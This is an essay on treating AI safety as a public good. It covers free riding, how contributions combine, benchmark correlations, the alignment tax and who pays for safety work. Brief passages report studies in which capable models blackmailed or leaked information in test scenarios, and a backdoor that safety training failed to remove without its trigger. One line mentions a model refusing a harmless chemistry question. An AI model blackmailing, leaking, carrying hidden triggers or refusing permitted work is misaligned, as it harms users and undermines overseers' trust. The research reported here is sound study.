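# Long-term funding and transparent oversight of AI safety as a collective good

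## What is a collective good, and why is AI safety called one?

A collective good, which economists more often call a public good, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically be kept from using. Examples include street lighting, national defence and a stable climate. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people benefit equally whether or not they pay, and governments often use taxes to make up the shortfall. In 2024, several groups of scientists and policy experts began to apply the idea to artificial intelligence, particularly AI safety.

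AI safety here means the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems. It includes safety research, such as alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), evaluation (testing what it can do and tends to do) and monitoring (watching it in use). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay for some of this work. If this work prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including the developers' competitors and people who have never used an AI model.

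### The two tests

A good is non-rival when one person's use leaves just as much for others. It is non-excludable when nobody can practically keep people who did not pay from benefiting. Each test has two possible answers, which makes four kinds of good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, fill the grid with international examples such as oil reserves and satellite networks. Everyday ones work as well:

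| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in the sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Collective good: street lighting |

The television channel shows why exclusion matters. Serving one more viewer costs almost nothing, as with a street lamp, but a password keeps out people who don't pay. A company can therefore charge for the channel, which gives it a reason to make it.

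A good can count as collective even when excluding people is physically possible, if doing so would be too expensive to be worthwhile. Mancur Olson credits this point to John Head's work on public goods in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson's definition of a collective good uses the exclusion test alone and always refers to a particular group. For example, a parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. Similarly, a safety method that one AI company publishes can be a collective good for the industry, the public, or both, and the size of the gains may be very different in each case.

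### How much of it should there be?

The economist Paul Samuelson answered this in 1954, in a paper that, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes, took just two and a half pages. Samuelson's condition is to supply the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, where "marginal" means "from one more unit":

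MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, n is the number of people who benefit, and MC is the cost of that unit.

The benefits add up because the good is non-rival. One more street lamp serves every household on the street, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them, whereas one more loaf of bread feeds only one household. Suppose a lamp costs 150 and each of twenty households values a fifth lamp at 10. The fifth lamp is worth 200 in total, so the street should have it. If a sixth is worth only 6 to each household, the total is 120 and the street should stop at five. A household deciding alone would not buy even the fifth, because it would pay 150 for a lamp it values at 10.

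Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the condition more formally, measuring each person's benefit by the private consumption that person would give up for the extra unit. Bergstrom adds that the condition holds in this form if the taxes that pay for the good do not distort other choices, such as how much people work. Real taxes do distort them, so the condition is a benchmark and can't determine a budget by itself. If a project comes in only one size, it is worth doing when its benefits to everyone add up to more than its cost.

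### Why groups don't simply pay

Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of clean air, where a person can benefit from everyone else's restraint while continuing to pollute. It treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the rest do, but if nobody contributes, all end up worse off than if everyone had.

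Olson argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it the way one person acts on a private interest. Many social scientists before him had assumed they would. A member of a group will pay for a collective good alone only if that member's own gain exceeds the whole cost. The more members there are, the smaller each one's share of the gain tends to be, and the less likely it is that anyone will pay alone. In a later dictionary article, *collective action* (2008), Olson noted that a member who acts for the group gets a tenth of the benefit if the group has ten identical members, and a millionth if it has a million.

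Large groups therefore need more than a common interest to get their members to contribute. They can use compulsion or what Olson calls a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed. Trade unions, for example, have made membership a condition of employment. Olson observed that even states, which can draw on patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, need more than voluntary contributions, and that no major state in modern history has supported itself on them alone.

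Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. The name overstates his view, since he expected small groups to provide some of a collective good, though usually too little. The part about large groups also faces a serious objection from the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who argues that they have more resources and more people who might contribute them, and that empirical research does not bear out a simple rule that they fail. A public of hundreds of millions may well include a few people rich enough and worried enough to fund a great deal. So Olson's argument is best read as a claim about what typical members with small stakes will do, though unusual members may act differently.

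### An example with ten developers

Suppose a safety programme costs 30. It would benefit ten developers by 10 each, perhaps by preventing an accident that would bring the whole industry into disrepute, and it would benefit the public by 900. (The numbers are invented.)

No developer pays for it alone, because it costs 30 and each developer gains only 10. The ten together gain 100, so as a group they should be willing to pay. Society as a whole, including the developers, gains 1,000 for the same 30.

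Olson called the outcome indeterminate in middling-sized groups like these ten developers, where bargaining decides whether they provide the good. If the ten split the bill evenly, each pays 3 and comes out 7 ahead, but a developer that drops out while the other nine carry on comes out 10 ahead. Four developers could fund the programme by themselves and still gain 2.5 each after paying 7.5, though each would rather be one of the six who pay nothing. If one of those four leaves, the remaining three would have to pay 10 each and gain nothing, so the programme probably collapses and the one who left loses too. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay, which a player in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not have.

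The outcome can change when the benefits are unequal. If one of the ten gained 40 from the programme, it would pay the full 30 and the other nine would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

The public's position is much worse than the developers'. If the numbers are in millions of dollars and the 900 is spread over 300 million people, each person gains three dollars, and nobody would notice if one of them didn't contribute. Olson expected groups like this to stay unorganised without compulsion or some separate reward, and his later examples include consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed.

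There are therefore two gaps. The first is between the 10 that one company gains and the 100 that the industry gains, and an agreement between ten companies could close it. The second is between the industry's 100 and the public's 1,000. An agreement among developers can't close this second gap, because the other 900 goes to people outside the agreement. Economists call such an effect an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not choose the action that caused it.

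At a cost of 30 only the gap among developers does any damage. The other one starts to matter when the programme gets more expensive:

| Cost of the programme | Who has a reason to pay for it | Worth it for society? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 | Any single developer | Yes |
| 10 to 100 | The developers, if they act together | Yes |
| 100 to 900 | The public, if it can organise | Yes |
| 900 to 1,000 | The public and the developers, if they share the bill | Yes |
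| Over 1,000 | Nobody | No |

If the programme costs 300, ten perfectly cooperative developers will turn it down, because it would cost them more than they would gain. They will also spend less than would be best for society when the size of the programme can vary. The industry receives a tenth of the total benefit, and if that proportion holds at every scale, developers acting together stop spending when one more unit of money would still bring society ten units of benefit. A single developer receives only a hundredth of the benefit, so it stops when one more unit would still bring society a hundred.

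This example is fairly optimistic because it leaves out competition. In it, a developer that skips the programme saves money but takes no customers from the others.

### Who applied the idea to AI safety

The phrase was in use by July 2024, when a Chinese working report titled *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report focuses mainly on governance and identifies knowledge and the capacity to govern AI as the goods to share.

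The best-known statement came out of a meeting in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024, the third session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) declares that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

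This is thin as economics, because there is no mention of rivalry, exclusion or free riding, and a risk can be global without its remedy being a collective good. The statement does include a list of demands. Under them, states would agree on emergency preparations, require developers to show that their most capable models are safe, subject to independent audits, and help set up global funds for research on safety and on ways of verifying developers' claims. In the archived text, the funds are meant to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but the target is a third in the version that Gardels (2024) printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

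Two other documents from the same month often appear beside it, though neither makes quite the same claim. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) uses the term for pooled scientific knowledge about AI, and argues separately that the technology "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone". *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, calls for "fostering AI as a global public good". This refers to AI itself, which looks more like the television channel than the street lamp because companies sell it by subscription. The declaration does commit its signatories to international cooperation on safety and to transparent research.

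Blomquist and colleagues applied the two tests to AI safety and described a market failure in which a company pays the full cost of safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit, so companies and countries are tempted to leave the spending to others. The sixteen co-authors, who work at institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, do not recommend particular policies. They find that the label fits some parts of AI safety better than others, and worry that it could obscure the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems.

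### From the label to three requirements

People who accept the argument usually conclude that AI safety needs lasting funding, cooperation and oversight. The Venice statement already includes all three, and the example shows where each comes from.

Some of the funding has to come from outside the industry because developers, even acting together, have no reason to pay for anything that costs more than their own benefit of 100. The funding also has to last. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety tools, unlike clean air, are made by people and need active maintenance. When new models make old tests obsolete, somebody has to pay for new ones, and an earlier grant does not improve any company's incentive to do so. The theory does not settle whether the money should come from taxes, donors or a levy on developers.

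Cooperation is needed because no single party's share of the benefit covers the cost. Ten companies may need only an agreement that each trusts the others to keep. The public has to act through governments, and because the benefits cross borders, governments can free ride on one another just as companies can.

The case for oversight starts from Olson's claim that a group can cooperate only if its members notice each other's contributions. He remarked that a group can help itself by publicising who has contributed and who has not. Safety work is hard to observe from outside. A company can announce a programme and understaff it, or it can label work as safety research when it mainly makes its models more capable, a practice that Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". If nine developers cannot tell whether the tenth has paid its 3, each has less reason to go on paying, and a government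 that funds or requires the work cannot tell what it is getting.

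## Which parts of AI safety are collective goods?

AI safety includes a lower chance of catastrophe, research papers and computer chips, and only some of these pass both tests for a collective good. This affects who will pay, because a company can charge only for what it can withhold.

### Sorting the parts

| Part of AI safety | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Collective good |
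| Published findings | No | No | Collective good |
| Published tests and benchmarks | Not at first | No | Collective good that wears out |
| Secret tests | No | Yes | Club good |
| Unpublished techniques | No | Yes | Club good |
| A product's reliability for its buyers | No | Yes | Club good |
| Expert staff and compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A lower risk of catastrophe is the clearest collective good that AI safety provides. Safeguards that stop a model from helping someone start an epidemic protect people even in countries where the developer has no customers, and the developer can't charge them for that protection.

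Published findings also pass both tests, but a finding that a developer keeps to itself is a club good. The developer then has a commercial reason to pay for the research, since it can advertise a safer product that competitors can't easily copy. Society benefits less than it could, because letting competitors use the finding would cost almost nothing. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrets to spread in the end, since AI safety researchers have usually shared their papers and code freely, but that depends on researchers continuing to share. A funder who wants a collective good should therefore pay for publication as well as research.

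Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, are harder to classify. Anyone can run a published benchmark without preventing others from using it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, and that most developers neither track nor disclose this. A model that has seen the answers can score well from memory, so a published test becomes less useful as it spreads. Keeping a test secret helps it stay useful for longer but prevents outsiders from checking it.

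Reliability is different because buyers will pay for it. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions wants one that makes few mistakes, and the developer can refuse access to banks that don't pay. Markets should supply much of this kind of safety without help. Developers have much less commercial reason to protect people who aren't customers, because the bank gains very little if the model also refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

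Expert staff and compute, the processing power needed to train and test models, are private goods. A researcher who spends the week on alignment can't spend it on something else. Funders therefore have to pay market prices for staff and compute, even when the resulting research is free to everyone, and they compete with companies that want the same people and chips to build stronger models.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

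Even for a true collective good, the shortfall depends on how contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed that contributions were simply summed, and he described two other possibilities. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with the defence of a city. If a wall's strength depends on all the work people put into it, their efforts add up. If attackers will climb over the lowest point, only the weakest effort matters, and if there are several walls and only the highest counts, only the best effort matters.

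Suppose three developers contribute 8, 5 and 1 units of effort. The table shows the protection they get and what happens if one of them adds a unit.

| How efforts combine | Protection now | Developer at 8 adds one | Developer at 5 adds one | Developer at 1 adds one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of all efforts | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single best effort | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

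Under the sum rule, a funder with one unit to give can give it to any developer. Under the weakest-effort rule, the funder should give it to the developer at 1, and under the best-effort rule, to the developer at 8. The developer at 5 would need four more units to exceed the current best effort.

Different teams' efforts to find flaws in models roughly add up, because each team that looks for ways around a model's safeguards may find some that the others missed, though some findings will overlap. Blomquist and colleagues' example of this kind of collective good is writing common safety-testing standards, which needs contributions from many parties.

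Protection against misuse depends largely on the developer with the weakest safeguards, because a person who wants help with a crime can use whichever model refuses least. Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about countries, comparing basic safety monitoring to disease surveillance, where an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest.

Only one team has to discover a new technique, so success depends on the single best effort. Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, as an example. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an organisation for such work, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER. It would bring leading experts together and give them large amounts of compute and access to developers' models.

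Many safeguards take only one good team to invent, but every developer has to install them, so a grant that pays for the invention may do nothing for the developer with the weakest safety measures.

### Who free rides in each case

Olson's point that a member pays alone only if its own gain exceeds the whole cost also applies to countries. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett writes that the United States had enough to gain from the polio vaccine to justify paying for it alone. CERN would probably not have been worth the cost to any single country, so several had to coordinate. According to a review of his book *Why Cooperate?*, several countries may each be able and willing to pay for something like deflecting an asteroid, but each would still prefer to have another country pay.

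Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be smaller than usual when the weakest effort determines the outcome and larger when the best effort does. A person who neglects the lowest stretch of wall reduces their own protection too, whereas somebody else's high wall makes a second one pointless. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed the prediction in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

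That might suggest that developers will look after the weakest-effort parts of AI safety by themselves. Varian's model shows why they may not. In it, party i tries to make this as large as possible:

vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

Here vᵢ is what a working system is worth to the party, xᵢ is its effort and cᵢ is the cost per unit of effort. F is the combined effort under whichever of the three rules applies, and P(F) is the chance that the system works. Under the sum rule, the party with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work and the others free ride. Under the weakest-effort rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by exceeding it.

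If all the parties are alike, the level they can settle on is also the best one for the group. But frontier developers differ in how much they have to lose from a disaster and in how much safeguards cost them. Varian finds that when costs differ, adding parties makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-effort rule, since each newcomer may turn out to be the weakest.

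Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this reasoning to change its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone.

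The argument has some force, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause, and real risks rarely depend only on the weakest effort. Suppose three developers have independent chances of 10%, 1% and 1% of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 11.8%. If the least careful developer halves its risk, the total falls to about 6.9%. If the other two eliminate theirs, it falls only to 10%. The careful developers can therefore still reduce the total risk on their own, but by much less than the careless one can.

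### When safety work makes models stronger

Some safety research also helps developers build more capable models, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which can help people both supervise a system and build a more powerful one. They think some work is easy to separate from capability, including shutdown mechanisms, access controls, incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very advanced models are harder to separate. They put evaluation in both groups, because a simple test protocol adds little to what models can do, but some evaluations rely on an AI system that can reason well.

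Publishing a safety finding makes it a collective good, but if the finding also makes models more capable, publishing it may raise the risk that the research was meant to lower. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines this problem between states, where joint safety research could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Cooperating on tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons would be difficult, because the tests may draw on information that governments keep secret.

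Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how closely safety and capability were linked in the models of the time. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most, to the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a Spearman correlation, where 100% means that the two rankings are identical and −100% means that they are exactly reversed.

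| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
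| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The list of safety tests included QuALITY because researchers had used it in experiments on supervising advanced models. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues noted that researchers applying for grants face a similar temptation.

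The findings also help determine who should pay for safety research. If a property improves whenever models get more capable, developers will tend to supply it while pursuing customers, and outside money can do more elsewhere. Ren and colleagues recommended working on problems that would remain as models grew. But a correlation between scores can't show whether a particular piece of research makes models stronger. A method that reduces sycophancy might still help a competitor, whatever correlation the table reports.

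A safety benchmark can look like a test of capability or of something else, depending on how researchers score it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and marks each as safe or unsafe. Average accuracy on the two kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the share of safe records correctly marked as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Ren and colleagues had earlier seen a similar split between two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

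Wang and colleagues also found that the benchmarks can't substitute for one another. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but was the worst at recognising safe behaviour in R-Judge. A weak model may do well on AgentHarm partly because it fails at tasks in general, including harmful ones. More capable models did worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −0.44). The samples are small, and the 0.16 figure was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. It would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of these figures, including those from 2024, or to assume that they hold for the models of late 2026.

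Better benchmark scores may not mean less harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. A funder who pays for better scores may therefore get very little reduction in risk, which is the collective good.

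### Objections to the label

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a collective good may dilute responsibility by making it sound like everyone's job. But a collective good doesn't require equal contributions. Barrett notes that the members of the UN Security Council, especially the permanent ones, decide which peacekeeping operations to support and also pay most of the cost. The UN climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", partly out of fairness to poorer ones. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food, because this keeps it clear who must do what. The label is therefore compatible with holding developers responsible, although a developer could still use it to argue that somebody else should pay.

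A deeper objection is that calling AI safety a collective good treats it as a market failure, when people may also have a right not to be harmed. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to gender or race. The applicant may never learn the reason and so can't complain. Deepak P. argues that talk of AI safety concentrates on visible failures and could give such systems "a veneer of safety". He is criticizing the AI safety agenda of governments and companies more than the economics of collective goods. Blomquist and colleagues count bias and violations of privacy as safety problems, and an economist can also count them as externalities, meaning harms that fall on other people.

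Still, counting them doesn't fully answer the complaint. Samuelson's condition adds up benefits across people, so a large enough gain to employers could outweigh the harm to the rejected applicant. A right is meant to rule out that trade-off. The collective-good argument can help decide how much to spend on preventing discrimination, but it can't establish that the applicant was wronged.

Calling AI safety a collective good might also discourage companies from funding it. If governments expect developers to give away whatever they learn about safety, a developer pays the full cost of its research and loses any advantage over its competitors. Blomquist and colleagues raise this as a possibility, and it is most plausible for unpublished techniques, which companies fund partly because they can keep them to themselves. It is much less plausible for reliability, which customers pay for anyway,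 or for basic research that no company was going to fund. A government could pay developers to publish, or use what Blomquist and colleagues call "trusted intermediaries" to pass on the main methods without the sensitive details. Either approach would take some care, because simply requiring publication could lead companies to do less safety research.

### Unsafe AI as a harm to others

Developers' undersupply of safety can also be described as a risk they impose on people who never agreed to it, much as a factory pollutes a river. In a similar vein, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argue in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that developers who train models on other people's writing and art stand to keep much of the profit while the harms fall on the public. Their proposal is aimed at lost jobs and an internet full of poor material rather than at catastrophe. They want a public trust to control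 training data and license it to developers for a share of their revenue.

The choice between the two descriptions affects who pays. Suppose a safeguard costs 300 and would spare the public 900 in damage. If safety is a service that the developer provides, the public should subsidize the safeguard with 300, for a net gain of 600. If unsafe AI is a harm, the developer should be charged 900 for the damage, and it will spend the 300 itself to avoid the charge. The developer adopts the safeguard in both cases. But the subsidy lowers the cost of running a dangerous business while the charge raises it, so over time they may lead to different amounts of dangerous activity.

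Varian works out what the bill should be when efforts add up. Take two parties, of which party 1 can prevent failures more cheaply. Left alone, party 1 stops when v₁P′ = c₁, where P′ is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance that the system works. If it must also pay for the other party's loss, v₂, whenever the system fails, it carries on until

(v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁

This is Samuelson's condition again. It can be met this way without a subsidy if a court or regulator knows how large the loss is and who could have prevented it most cheaply.

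This kind of strict liability, under which a party pays for damage however careful it was, can fail when safety depends on the weakest effort. The other party also has to do its share, and a promise of full compensation removes its incentive to do so. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. A legal minimum for safeguards would have much the same effect, and it could apply before anyone got hurt.

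That last point matters for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Regulation can make up for some of this weakness. Neither lawsuits nor regulation does much for basic research, because no court can hold a developer liable for failing to discover a method that nobody knows. The harm description is therefore most useful for safeguards that developers already know how to build. Discovering better ones will probably still require a subsidy, or a developer with enough to gain to pay for the work alone.

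## Who pays for safety work and who gains from it?

A developer gets back some of what it spends on safety, because customers prefer models they can trust and fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits. The rest of the benefit goes to other people. The amount of safety work a developer will pay for on its own depends on its cost and on how much of the benefit the developer can keep.

### What safety work costs a developer

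Of the resources that safety work uses, compute is the easiest to measure. Safety work took up about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together. OpenAI says that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Comparing the two numbers would be misleading, because Anthropic's is a share of its research and development compute and OpenAI's is the extra compute for monitoring alone.

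Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a developer can take compute for safety research from capability research or from the compute that serves customers, so customers may bear part of the burden.

Some safeguards cost money once, and others cost money every time somebody uses the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence against people who retrain a model to make it harmful. The defence makes each step of safety training about four times as expensive, but the finished model costs no more to run. The safeguard in *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) works while the model is answering. On one small open model, it raised the time per response from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. A faster setting roughly doubled the original time and kept about 80% of the safety benefit.

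A large developer can spread the one-off cost of safety work over many users. If the work costs $100 million, that is $1 each for 100 million users but $10 each for 10 million. Costs that come with every answer don't fall per user in this way. Safeguards can also lose a developer customers. If a model refuses a chemistry student's harmless question, the student may take it to a competitor, and the refusal will have prevented no harm.

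The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. The delay needn't cost that much, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, but customers may leave for a competitor with a better one. Mowshowitz thinks something similar had already slowed Anthropic's growth that quarter, after a period when its models compared less well with others.

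A developer that moves a researcher to safety pays their salary and also loses their work on the product. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

### The alignment tax

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax or safety tax, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it using a set of general tests:

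tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A model that drops from 80 to 77 has paid a tax of three points.

It's unclear how often making a model safer reduces its other abilities, a loss known as the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable and cites an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety came with larger losses in general ability. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, cautions that studies of the tax measure different things and don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

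The older results support the more cautious view. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse on some language tests after training on people's ratings of its answers, but that mixing in some of the original kind of training greatly reduced the decline. Another team found that training on ratings made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) somewhat less capable, while models with 13 and 52 billion improved. Some alignment training also teaches a model to do what users ask, which is much of what makes the model worth buying.

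Canale measured a different cost, the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard. The assumption is that effort B depends on model size N as

B = aNᵅ

where a sets the starting cost and α sets how fast it grows. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times the effort. Below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in line with the model.

| Problem to correct | Measured α | Effort for a model ten times larger |
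| --- | --- | --- |
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky attitudes the model states | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Vulnerability to attack (text classifiers) | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.89 | 8 times |

These figures are encouraging, though the last is too uncertain to show that α is below 1. The models tested were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. For false answers and risky attitudes, α rose towards 1 among the larger models tested, so extrapolating from the averages could understate the cost.

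Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Without that knowledge, safety training failed at four of the five model sizes. For a fault like this, a developer may need to pay for better ways to find it before more training helps much.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add and does little damage to a model's general ability, and reports that its own method has only a marginal effect on ability. Outside funders can therefore get more safety from developers, even without paying them directly, by funding research that makes safeguards easier to add and less damaging to ability.

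### Who gets the benefits

| Who gains | What they gain | Does the developer get paid for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | A better reputation, more customers, fewer lawsuits | Yes |
| Its business customers | Fewer expensive mistakes | Partly, through higher fees |
| Its competitors | Methods to copy and a more trusted industry | Rarely |
| The public | Fewer accidents and less misuse | No |

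Even the reputation a company earns through safety work partly benefits its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that customers often know more about an industry's reputation than about the safety of each product, so a careless company can benefit from its competitors' care. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, uses nuclear power as an example. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and built an unusually effective system for policing themselves, backed by federal regulators.

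Nuclear plant owners also had a reason to keep their problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. A shared reputation can thus encourage an industry to be safer, to hide its problems, or both.

### Why copying discourages research

The competitors' gains include spillovers, the part of a research result's value that goes to people who didn't pay for it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), gives the standard account of why spillovers lead to too little research. It treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. The first buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and resell it. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then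 they have no need to pay.

Suppose a small laboratory finds a way to detect when a model is lying. To persuade a developer to buy the method, it may have to explain how it works, and the developer's engineers could then build their own version. A patent would help only partly. Arrow notes that using an idea tends to reveal it and that staff take what they know to their next employer. Other researchers can also build on a discovery without copying it. In Arrow's example, the discovery that one metal resists heat prompts others to test related metals, and it is hard to imagine a patent system that could charge for that use of the discovery.

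Sharing information costs almost nothing, so the best price for it once it exists is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that a market economy would probably spend too little on research.

This can't fully explain a shortage of safety research, because ideas about capability leak too, yet investors still fund that work. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers can recover the cost of capability research by selling access to a stronger model, and they can do the same for some safety research if it makes the product more reliable. The shortage should be worst for findings that are easy to copy and mainly protect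 people who aren't customers.

Trout reaches a similar conclusion by separating improvements to existing methods from exploratory research. Developers have put a lot of work into refining training on human feedback, which they use in their products. Trout expects them to spend too little on exploring new approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, because the costs come early and much of the benefit would go to others.

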